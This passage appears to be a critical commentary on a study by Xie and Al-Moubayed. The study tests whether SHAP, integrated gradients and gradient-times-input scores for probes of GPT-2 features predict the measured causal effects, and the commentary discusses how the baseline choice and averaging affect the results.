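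| Probe and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: SHAP, IG and gradient × (x − x') | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear: weight alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network: IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network: gradient × (x − x') | 0.20 | −0.03 |

In smaller tests, each with 20 randomly chosen features, no result remained significant. For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that they identify causes.

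That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that the methods explain the probes badly. All three methods give the same scores for the linear probe, and those scores are exact, so the mismatch must have another cause. One may be that the scores explain a probe, while the test measures GPT-2's own output.

The baseline may account for much of the failure on direction. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, so for the linear probe each one equals

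wi · (mean of xi in the 2,000 sentences − mean of xi in the 100 background sentences)

Because both samples come from the same dataset, the difference between their means and the sign of the score are mostly due to chance. The weight wi doesn't have this problem. It is also the right quantity for this test, because the effect of adding a fixed amount to a feature depends on the slope rather than the feature's contribution.

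Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero in 100 sentences. Zeroing a feature that is already zero has no effect, even if the mean baseline has given it a score. When they included such inactive features, the linear probe's scores for individual sentences predicted the size of the effects much better than the averages did (correlations of 0.41 and −0.27). Among active features only, this advantage disappeared (0.20 and 0.29). The individual scores still predicted the direction of the effects better (0.14 and −0.31). However, 0.14 is a weak correlation, and random signs alone wouldn't explain a correlation as negative as −0.31.

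Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change, either deleting the only emotional word or appending a clause such as "it was wonderful". They then checked whether the scores singled out the features whose activations had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 for added clauses and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also contribute, since an added clause is next to the last token, where they compute the scores. The baseline may contribute too, because a feature that the deletion switches off is zero in the edited sentence, so its score is the same as in any other sentence where it is inactive. Using the original sentence as the baseline would single out the changed features, but Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected this because it would build the answer into the scores.
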